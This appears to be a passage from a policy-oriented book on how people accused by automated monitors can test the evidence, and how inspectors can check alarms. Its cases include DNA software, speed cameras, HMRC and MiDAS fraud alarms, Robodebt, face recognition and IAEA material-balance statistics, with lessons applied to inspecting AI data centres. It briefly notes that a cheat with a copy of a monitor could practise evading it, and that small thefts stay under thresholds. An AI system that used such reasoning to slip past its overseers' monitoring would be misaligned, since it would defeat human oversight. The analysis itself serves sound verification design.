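*State v. Pickett* (2021) was a murder case involving TrueAllele, one of the two DNA programs that gave such different results for the same sample. The vendor objected that reading the program's 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take more than eight years, and offered an inspection on restrictive terms. A New Jersey appeals court ordered the vendor to give the defence's experts proper access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The judges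 thought the defence needed access to test whether the program was reliable enough for its results to be admitted.

Reading code works best for finding mistakes that rarely show up in tests, such as the third-breath mistake. It works much less well for neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. If the monitor is a neural network, the accused would learn more by running it on cases they choose.

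### Germany opens the measurement data

German courts treat an officially approved speed camera as a "standardised measurement procedure". If the police used a calibrated camera according to its instructions, the judge need only note the type of camera and subtract a fixed tolerance from the speed. The judge investigates further only if the driver points to a specific reason to think the reading is wrong. This resembles the English presumption, except that it applies only after the camera has passed tests.

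In case 2 BvR 1616/18, a driver facing a fine and a one-month driving ban asked for the camera's raw data. The authorities refused, and the lower courts saw no need for the data because the procedure was standardised. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the driver's favour. It accepted the standardised procedure but held that a fair trial includes access to existing information outside the court's file. Drivers need this access to look for the specific errors that the courts expect them to name. The driver must ask in good time, and the information must be connected to the alleged offence and potentially relevant to the defence.

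This avoids the circle that trapped the subpostmasters, and the burden is small because only drivers who ask get the data. But drivers can get only the data that the camera stored. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland held that a court could not rely on a camera that stored too little data for anyone to check its result. Courts elsewhere disagreed, and in 2023 the federal court rejected complaints from drivers who claimed a right to have such data stored. A manufacturer can therefore defeat the right of access by designing a camera that stores no data. Any agreement that relies on monitors should specify which readings they must keep, and for how long.

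### The EU requires an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had judged her a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached that result. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in her case (C-203/22) that EU data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of how the system actually used their personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

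If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or the data protection regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't deny the customer access in every case that involves a trade secret.

An explanation is most helpful when the system used wrong information or ignored an innocent cause. It would have done little for a subpostmaster such as Misra. The Post Office could truthfully have told her that her shortfall was the difference between the cash Horizon expected and the cash in her branch, and that more cash would have removed it, but neither statement would have exposed a bug. The right to an explanation also belongs to people rather than companies or states, so the owner of a data centre would probably need a similar right written into a treaty or contract.

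I would rank access to the data and a rerun above both the source code and an explanation for most disputes.

 They cost little to provide, and they let the accused find an error without relying on the operator's account of how the system works.

### Reasons to keep a monitor secret

The best reason for keeping the monitor secret is that a cheat with a private copy could practise evading it. This justifies refusing to give the accused a copy, but not refusing a supervised rerun of the monitor on the readings behind a single alarm.

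Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information from the accused, because a vendor that sells evidence for use against people can expect some scrutiny. The data-centre owner has secrets too, and may be able to prove its innocence only by showing inspectors valuable code.

If a government reveals that its intelligence agencies intercepted a message or photographed a building, the other side may work out how they did it and stop it from happening again. Even a harmless-looking detail, such as the time of a photograph, can identify the satellite that took it.

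### Protective orders and independent experts

A protective order lets the accused's experts examine secret material but not publish it, which can keep what they find from other defendants. In 2016 an expert working under such an order found that a DNA program used by New York City's laboratory dropped some data from its calculations without any notice. The public could not read the code until a judge lifted the order the following year. Orders should at least allow experts to report faults to everyone else accused based on the same software.

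A court or treaty body could also appoint an independent expert to examine the monitor and report only conclusions. The accused then has to trust the expert's judgement as well as their honesty. In *Chun*, two competent firms read the same code and disagreed about its quality. A court with only one expert would not have heard about the disagreement.

In some British hearings involving secret intelligence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the accused, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The advocate can challenge weak reasoning but may not know that a suspicious power reading came from a weather simulation, because only the computer's owner could have explained that.

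### Split samples

Anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask it to test B and can attend or send a representative when it opens the bottle. If B doesn't confirm the result, the positive finding normally doesn't stand. This lets the athlete check the result without learning all the laboratory's methods.

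Testing the second bottle is a good way to detect a mix-up or contamination in the first analysis. It can't detect anything that went wrong before the sample was split or show how the substance got into the athlete's body. It also can't detect a swap of the urine in both bottles, because the two results will still agree. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced dirty urine with clean.

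The equivalent for a data centre is to give the owner and the inspectors identical sealed copies of the meter readings as the meter takes them. Neither side could then alter the record unnoticed, but both copies would contain the same errors if the meter was wrong. A second meter that the owner chose would be a stronger check.

### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors face an extreme version of the problem when they verify disarmament. They may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals secrets about the design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement but shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007.

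The host fears that the equipment used to measure its warhead will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. One solution is for the two sides to design the equipment together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another away to dismantle. The inspector can't take away the one that measured the warhead, because it might still hold secrets, so nobody fully examines the device that produced the result.

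In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, by sending neutrons through each and counting those that reach a set of detectors. Suppose that N neutrons should reach a particular detector if the object is genuine. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of T − N, where T is the same total for every detector. If M neutrons then arrive, the detector shows

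(T − N) + M

which is T, apart from random variation, if the object matches the reference. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake produces a pattern.

The host could preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which one goes behind the reference and which behind the object. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of putting it behind the wrong item and exposing the trick. After ten independent rounds, the host's chance of going undetected is 1 in 1,024.

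Neither approach proves that the reference was a real warhead, or that the host has no other warheads hidden elsewhere. Both also work better for confirming a declaration than for settling a dispute. If the light turns red and the host blames a misaligned detector, the barrier hides the data that would settle the question. A data-centre owner who was shown only "over the limit" would have the same problem. Before using such a device, the parties should agree on what follows a disputed red light, such as a repeat measurement with another copy of the device or a private examination by experts both sides accept.

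### When the accuser still refuses

Sometimes no arrangement can both protect a secret and give the accused a fair chance to test the evidence. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask to replace secret evidence with a summary. If the judge decides that a summary would be unfair, the government must either disclose the evidence or risk having the judge dismiss the charge.

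Inspectors could follow the same principle without a judge. A government that won't reveal how it learned of a training run could still use the information to request an inspection, but not to justify destroying the chips. If the inspectors then find the run in the owner's records, the government can make its case from those records and keep its source secret.

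## Checking fraud alarms before penalising anyone

Most benefit fraud alarms come from a computer comparing two sets of ordinary records and finding a mismatch. The agency can often check a third set to see whether the mismatch has an innocent explanation. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped making this check and suspended people's payments without it, and thousands of families temporarily lost money they were entitled to.

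### Passengers with no recorded return

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. A claimant may not hear from HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a family that emigrates without reporting it can keep collecting the benefit for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families using passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

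The data consist mainly of the details that airlines send before a flight leaves, so they include people who never boarded. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving. HMRC also had only flight records at first, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry looked like an emigrant. An alarm meant the records showed a departure and no return for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned HMRC that an alarm was a reason to make enquiries and couldn't settle where anyone lived.

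HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs that claimants still had a British job. This check removed another 527 people, or 12 percent of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 2,245 of them ineligible. That is 61 percent of the enquiries, or 54 percent if you include the people cleared by the employment check.

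Because the sample was random, these figures also give a rough false-alarm rate. The travel data wrongly flagged 1,938 of about 198,000 eligible claimants, or 1 percent. Nearly half the alarms were still wrong, because only about 1 percent of the people sampled were found claiming from abroad. The detection rate is unknown, since the pilot didn't investigate claimants the travel data hadn't flagged.

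### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the employment check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the enquiry. It also sent everyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of a six-page one. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years rather than 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

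Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks. These changes meant that the pilot had validated a process HMRC no longer used. The board approved the wider use of the data based on that pilot, but HMRC didn't tell it about the changes, and the board's rules didn't require HMRC to.

HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It had done so in the pilot too, but now the suspensions also affected people whose payroll records would have cleared them. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One claimant hadn't boarded her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Another had missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

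People in Northern Ireland had a particular problem, because many fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody records their return. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 82 of them ineligible. That is 10 percent, compared with 39 percent across the whole rollout. HMRC could have predicted the difference, because the gap in the data was already documented.

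### Why 54 percent and 38 percent are hard to compare

As of April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38 percent of the 23,794 cases as ineligible, compared with 54 percent of the matches in the pilot. Moving the employment check affected how many innocent people lost payments, but it can't by itself explain the lower share, because the National Audit Office counted the people cleared by that check in both totals, whether HMRC cleared them before or after stopping their payments. Excluding everyone the check cleared, the share found ineligible still fell from 61 percent to about 49 percent.

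HMRC's own explanation is that it became easier to prove eligibility. When complaints mounted in October, it began to let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending any documents. The auditors thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also brought back the employment check in a simpler form, which it considered less robust. The simpler check cleared 22 percent of the cases, compared with 13 percent in the pilot. If HMRC's explanation is right, some of the people it cleared were living abroad.

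But the pilot's figure could be too high. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so its count of ineligible claimants may include some who lived in Britain but never saw the letter or couldn't gather the documents. The five-year search could also have produced more false alarms, because a longer period gives more chances for a missing return record. HMRC could test its explanation by checking a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone against school or medical records.

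The interim figures were misleading as well. In mid-November 2025, HMRC still expected about 64 percent of cases to prove ineligible, according to an internal report described by The Detail. Figures from Marks show that 8 percent of the cases closed by the end of December were found ineligible, rising to 41 percent by February. Eligible claimants had a reason to answer quickly, while many of the other cases probably stayed open until a deadline passed. Judging a monitor by the first cases to close tends to understate how often it was right.

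### The savings and the harm

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, but it opened fewer enquiries than planned. Based on the pilot, it had predicted savings of £366 million over five years, or about £14 for each £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3 for each £1 from such schemes. Marks now expects the five-year total to be lower. The savings are still large, and most of the roughly 9,300 people HMRC has found ineligible had presumably been receiving benefits they shouldn't have.

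About 14,400 of the families were eligible. Some told journalists about the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the stress of having to produce bank statements and medical records. HMRC staff had to answer more than 22,500 calls from claimants. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. HMRC cites the low figure as a sign that the harm was limited, but it may equally be low because few people have the energy to claim for a few weeks of distress.

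Within two to four weeks of recognising the problem, HMRC had stopped opening enquiries and brought back the employment check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It had finished 93 percent of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the end of December, but couldn't tell the auditors how long the average family waited for its money.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first and uses ferry and rail data as well as flight data. It leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. Claimants have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and a further month before it makes a final decision. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four. Marks reported that by late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and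 closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, and that share will rise if the remaining cases follow the earlier pattern. HMRC is again considering a longer search period, this time with safeguards.

### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS decide who was guilty of fraud. Starting in October 2013, MiDAS compared claimants' statements with records from employers and government bodies. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes how the system worked, as alleged by people who sued over it.

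One method MiDAS used was "income spreading", which divided a person's income for a three-month quarter evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the next eight. Spread over thirteen weeks, her earnings come to $500 a week, so she seems to have concealed $500 in every week that she claimed. MiDAS treated this kind of mismatch as fraud, although the calculation doesn't establish that she received too much money or that she intended to deceive, and fraud required a finding of both.

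MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which didn't say what had aroused suspicion. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. One possible answer was "I needed the money". Certain answers, or failing to reply within ten days, led automatically to a finding of fraud.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. According to the lawsuit, the agency sent it to their online accounts, but MiDAS was searching claims up to six years old, and many people had long since stopped checking those accounts. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, but most learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds.

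Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that soon after MiDAS started, the number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the earlier average. As with the Horizon prosecutions, the jump was a reason to test the software. But more findings also brought more money into the state fund that received the penalties and interest, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, as Michigan Public reported in *State review*.

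The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in August 2015, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the federal Labor Department told her that a finding of fraud requires a complete investigation and a chance for the accused to rebut the allegations. The director disputed that the rules prohibited automated findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court held that the agency's forms didn't adequately tell people that it was accusing them of fraud.

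The agency reviewed its old findings in stages. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported the first results, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final ones:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
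| Decided entirely by computer, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People usually quote the 93 percent figure, but the 85 percent figure covers more cases. Neither means that the claimants were entitled to all their benefits. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often flagged real overpayments but wrongly classified them as fraud. Many of these alarms would have been useful if the agency had only asked for the overpayments back.

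The state refunded more than $20.8 million. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that by then some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and that in 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 of them. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

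### What makes human review real

The 44 percent error rate is in some ways the most worrying, because an investigator was supposed to have looked at those cases. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but the two groups of cases are not directly comparable, because the agency might have referred the more suspicious cases to investigators. More of the fraud findings in those cases would then have been correct anyway.

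"Human involvement" can also mean very little. Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* reproduces a court's description of MiDAS as a series of automated stages: a flag, a questionnaire, a determination, a notice and collection. A person could carry out any of them except producing the questionnaire. An employee who applied the software's rules to a claimant's questionnaire would have been involved, but would have repeated most of the software's mistakes.

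HMRC told the National Audit Office that it didn't use automated decision-making and that a member of staff made each decision to suspend payments. But the temporary staff had no employment check to carry out before suspending payments, so they were unlikely to discover that an alarm was false.

A reviewer therefore needs information that the monitor didn't use. In Michigan, this could have been the employer's record of which weeks the claimant had worked. After the lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to collect wage records that let it assign wages to particular weeks (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). The reviewer should also have to judge each part of the accusation separately and write down the evidence for it, including any evidence that the claimant intended to deceive, because the reviewer will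 then notice when there isn't any.

Reviewers need time as well. In its busiest week HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking them all would take about 47 people working full-time for a week. An agency without enough reviewers should open fewer enquiries, as HMRC did in 2026.

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the computer. Charette describes an American system for rating veterans' disabilities that awarded significantly more than human raters would have. Staff later overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings. A low override rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the monitor is very accurate. To tell the difference, managers can mix alarms they know are false into the reviewers' normal work and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve most of these, their approval of the monitor's own alarms is almost no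 evidence that those alarms are correct.

### Robodebt and the burden of old payslips

Australia made a similar mistake to Michigan's on a larger scale. The scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so where the department had no better information, it divided the annual figure by 26. A man who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed.

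Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt left that work to recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier or accept a debt based on averaged income. Charette reported in 2018 that more than 20 percent of the notices were mistaken or greatly overstated the debt. That figure understated the problem, because debts based only on averaging had no legal basis, as the government conceded in court in 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

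In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. It also found that officials had misled the cabinet about the need for new legislation. Better software would not have fixed the averaging, because an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

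### Face-recognition matches as leads

Many American police departments have a rule to prevent this kind of mistake. When detectives search a database for a face from a security camera, the software returns photographs of people who look similar. Under the rule, detectives can treat a match as a lead to investigate but not, by itself, as grounds for an arrest.

It matters whether further evidence is independent of the alarm. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from the shop's camera. A woman had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she worked for the shop's security contractor and had seen only the video, not the theft itself. Her identification therefore relied on the same footage as the software's match.

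Identification by a real eyewitness would add only limited support to a match. The software finds the people in a huge database who most resemble the culprit, so an innocent man whom it selects will probably look right to a witness too, and the two identifications are far from independent. Detroit accepted this point when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match and a photo line-up that followed directly from it. They need separate evidence that connects the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record that puts him near the shop.

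Departments often break such rules. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on 23 police departments that had detailed records of how they used face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people with no evidence beyond the software's match, in most cases against their own policies. The Post also looked at eight known wrongful arrests and found that police could have avoided most of them by taking basic steps such as checking an alibi. Departments with detailed records aren't a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower, but these cases show that a written rule doesn't guarantee a second check. The rule would be easier to enforce if officers had to list the independent evidence when they apply for an arrest warrant, because a judge could then refuse an application that listed none.

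### The order of the checks

An agency should start with the checks that place no burden on innocent people. Before sending any letters, it can list the innocent ways to trigger the alarm and remove the cases that fit them. HMRC could have listed cancelled trips, ferry crossings and the Irish land border from what it already knew about the data. Next, the agency should consult a source that could contradict the alarm, such as payroll records. A check like this clears some people but doesn't incriminate the rest. For example, the payroll system doesn't cover the self-employed, so the lack of a payroll record is little evidence against them.

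The agency should then tell the remaining people what it suspects and why. A letter that names the flight and asks for proof of return lets an honest traveller answer with one or two documents. Michigan's questionnaire left people to guess what they were suspected of, which made a denial hard to support with evidence.

Giving people time to answer before stopping their money costs relatively little. A family with the average number of children currently receives about £170 of Child Benefit a month. If HMRC had waited a month before suspending anyone in the first rollout, it would have paid roughly £1.6 million more to the 9,300 people it found ineligible, compared with its estimated savings of £60 million. By the cost threshold set out earlier, when an alarm has a 38 percent chance of being right, immediate suspension makes sense only if it does an innocent family less than about £100 of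 harm. A month without the money could easily do more harm than that to a family that relies on it.

HMRC defended suspension partly by arguing that it gets people's attention. The Detail quotes an internal report that listed this as a benefit, and few claimants in the pilot had attended the telephone interviews HMRC offered. The argument has some merit, but it supports suspending only people who ignore a first letter, as HMRC now does.

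A failure to reply is still ambiguous. Someone who has emigrated is less likely to receive a letter sent to an old British address, so silence is some evidence that they have left. But an innocent person who never saw the message would also fail to reply, as happened in Michigan. Silence can justify a suspension that the agency will reverse on request, but not a finding of fraud with a fourfold penalty.

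Police can't always give notice, because a suspect might flee or destroy evidence. An agency might also have to freeze a large payment before a fraudster moves the money abroad. The accused then has no chance to explain first, so the independent evidence has to be stronger, and the hearing should follow soon after the action. These reasons for acting without notice didn't apply to Child Benefit, which HMRC pays in small regular amounts.

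When an alarm turns out to be wrong, the agency should restore the money at once and look for other cases with the same cause. After the first few families showed that they had come home through Dublin, HMRC could have searched its files for everyone else in Northern Ireland who had flown out and not back. The agency should also record how long each wrongly suspended family waits for its money. HMRC tracked the losses it had prevented but had no target for how quickly it corrected its mistakes.

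## Accusing a state that controls the site

HMRC could check its alarms against payroll records that claimants could not alter. Nuclear inspectors rarely have such independent evidence. The state under suspicion keeps the accounts, controls access to the site and decides whether to answer questions, and no police force can make it let the inspectors in.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked under these conditions for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges them to accept the Agency's checks, known as safeguards. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement based on a model text from 1972. They may still enrich uranium or extract plutonium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors look for diversion, the offence of using nuclear material for weapons.

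### What inspectors compare

Safeguards start with a declaration. A state must list its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and related facilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. Most alarms are a mismatch between this declaration and something inspectors have measured.

Inspectors check quantities by drawing up a material balance, which compares what went into a plant with what came out and what is still there. Between visits they rely on cameras and on numbered seals that are hard to open without leaving a trace. If a seal is broken or the footage has a gap, inspectors can no longer rule out that someone took material, though neither shows that anyone did. They call this a loss of "continuity of knowledge".

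In June 2021, for example, an attack that Iran blamed on terrorists damaged IAEA cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the cameras, and the IAEA couldn't install new ones until December, so there is no footage of what the workshop made in those six months.

Environmental samples can reveal activities that a state never declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the microscopic particles that stick to them. Inspectors usually take several wipes in each place, which gives some of the protection of a split sample. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, so a particle with 50 percent is very good evidence that somebody enriched uranium, but it may have arrived on second-hand equipment or a visitor's shoe.

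### The arithmetic of a missing bomb

The material balance is a subtraction:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the material balance would be zero, but real measurements have errors. A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the balance has a standard error of 1 percent of that amount, or 80 kg, it will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three even with no theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, which is a tenth of the standard error.

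Suppose inspectors set the alarm threshold so that an honest plant exceeds it in only 5 percent of years. For errors that follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. The monitor's detection rate then depends on how much plutonium the operator takes:

| Plutonium removed in a year | Chance of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% | |
| 8 kg | 6.1% | 1.2 |
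| 80 kg | 26% | 5.2 |
| 132 kg | 50% | 10 |
| 263 kg | 95% | 19 |

An operator who takes 8 kg, enough for one bomb, barely changes the chance of an alarm. If inspectors put the probability of such a theft at 1 percent beforehand, an alarm would raise it to only 1.2 percent. A year without an alarm is equally weak evidence that nothing was taken, because it is almost as likely after a theft of 8 kg as after no theft. The chance of an alarm would reach 95 percent only if the operator took enough for more than thirty bombs.

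Balancing the books every month helps detect a sudden theft. If the uncertainty is still 1 percent, the standard error for one month is only 6.7 kg. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would give an honest operator a 46 percent chance of at least one alarm. To reduce that to 5 percent, inspectors would have to set the monthly threshold at about 17.5 kg. An operator could stay far below it by taking two-thirds of a kilogram a month. Adding up the monthly results would not reveal the theft either if a badly calibrated instrument caused the errors, since they would all go in the same direction.

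Large discrepancies can occur in plants that nobody suspects. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than it should have, a shortfall of about 3 percent. Officials later attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost to waste or decay and to earlier overestimates. That left 59 kg unexplained, nominally enough for seven bombs. Few people concluded that Japan was building bombs, because inspectors had been watching the plant throughout and nothing else pointed to diversion.

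An accusation therefore needs corroboration from something other than the scales. Camera footage showing that nobody opened the plutonium store, or particles from a process the state never declared, are subject to different kinds of error from the material balance.

### From a discrepancy to a finding

In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) distinguishes discrepancies, inconsistencies that the IAEA and the state can readily resolve, from anomalies, which could point to diversion or stop the IAEA from reaching a conclusion. An unresolved anomaly may go to the Board of Governors.

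A settled discrepancy can reopen. In March 2022 inspectors measured uranium that Iran had moved from a laboratory to a processing plant and dissolved there, and the amount didn't match Iran's figures. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, and the IAEA considered the matter settled. In October 2024 Iran withdrew the correction, and the IAEA no longer considered the matter settled. The corrected figures had also implied that Iran under-reported the laboratory's uranium twenty years earlier. An American ambassador asked whether some uranium metal was still missing and what Iran had used it for.

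Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has failed to comply, it must call on the state to do so and must inform the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board consists of 35 governments, some of them rivals or allies of the accused, and they decide the finding by vote. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

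The Board does not always find a state non-compliant for hiding nuclear work. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board considered the breach very serious but did not find South Korea non-compliant, and it made no such finding against Egypt over undeclared work there. Carlson points to innocent causes in both countries, such as poor training and weak regulators. That may well be right, but a state with fewer friends on the Board could reasonably doubt that it would be treated the same way.

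### "Not able to verify"

Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model agreement set out what the Board can do when the facts are unclear. Under paragraph 18, it can decide that an action by the state, such as opening a building, is "essential and urgent" to verify that there has been no diversion. The state must then act without delay, even if it has started a formal dispute about the demand.

Paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state to the Security Council if the Agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board must first consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson, drawing on a history of the negotiations written by American participants, explains that the drafters expected the Agency would rarely be able to prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act anyway. They also wanted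 to protect states from being reported over trivial matters.

Read literally, paragraph 19 would allow a report on almost any state. Even with an honest operator, the Agency can never verify from the material balance at the plutonium plant that nobody took 8 kg. An inability to verify is suspicious only if the state's actions caused it, rather than the limits of the Agency's instruments.

Carlson addresses much of this problem by arguing that the Board should apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. On his reading, the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the Board can't infer diversion just because it doesn't know what the material was for. The Agency also has to investigate any reasonable explanation seriously before rejecting it.

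He makes the Board's task easier in two situations. If a state failed to declare material or activities, the burden shifts to the state to satisfy the Agency that the failure had nothing to do with diversion. If a state refuses to cooperate at all, the refusal is itself a serious breach of the agreement, so the Board doesn't need to decide whether diversion took place.

Shifting the burden of proof to the state makes sense when the state has the records and the witnesses. It is less fair when the question is how a few specks of uranium reached a warehouse fifteen years ago, because even an honest government may not know. The Board could allow for that by judging the state on whether it has searched properly and let inspectors search too, rather than on whether it has found the answer.

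"More likely than not" is also a low standard given what may follow. Under the threshold explained earlier, it suits an action that would do about as much harm if there were no breach as inaction would if the breach were real. A request for access easily meets that condition, and a report to the Security Council might. Sanctions or bombing would need much stronger evidence, but the Board cannot control whether governments wait for it.

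The Board had stronger evidence against Syria than a bare balance of probabilities would require. Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and in 2011 the Director General assessed that it was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria said that uranium particles found at the site came from the Israeli missiles. The Agency considered that improbable, partly because the particles had the wrong composition, and the Board made a finding against Syria.

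### Declared material or all material?

Another dispute about the proper standard concerns what the IAEA is entitled to check. Ford (2012) debated this with the law professor Daniel Joyner and the verification expert Andreas Persbo in *IAEA Legal Standards*. At the time, the IAEA was reporting that Iran had not diverted any declared material, but the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

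Joyner argued that only the statement about declared material mattered. He read Iran's agreement as authorising the IAEA to verify that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA had verified that, so in his view Iran was complying. The IAEA would have needed the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared material. This was a later, voluntary agreement with wider inspection rights, which Iran had signed but never ratified. He thought that by going further the IAEA had exceeded its authority and damaged its reputation for independence.

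Ford, a former American official, replied that the agreement gives the Agency the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities in Iran, so it must be able to ask whether the declaration is complete. Persbo agreed and borrowed a comparison from Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. A tax inspector checks that the reported income is correct, but may also check whether the taxpayer has left some out.

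Ford and Persbo have the better argument about scope. Joyner's reading would let a state escape the treaty's central check by not declaring its bomb material. Carlson adds that paragraph 19 covers material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared and didn't.

But Joyner's objection does expose a weakness in the Agency's wording. The IAEA doesn't give the wider assurance to any state that lacks an Additional Protocol, so the lack of that assurance is, by itself, hardly evidence against Iran. Readers who take "unable to provide credible assurance" as an accusation mistake a limit of the Agency's monitoring for a sign of guilt.

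### North Korea's plutonium

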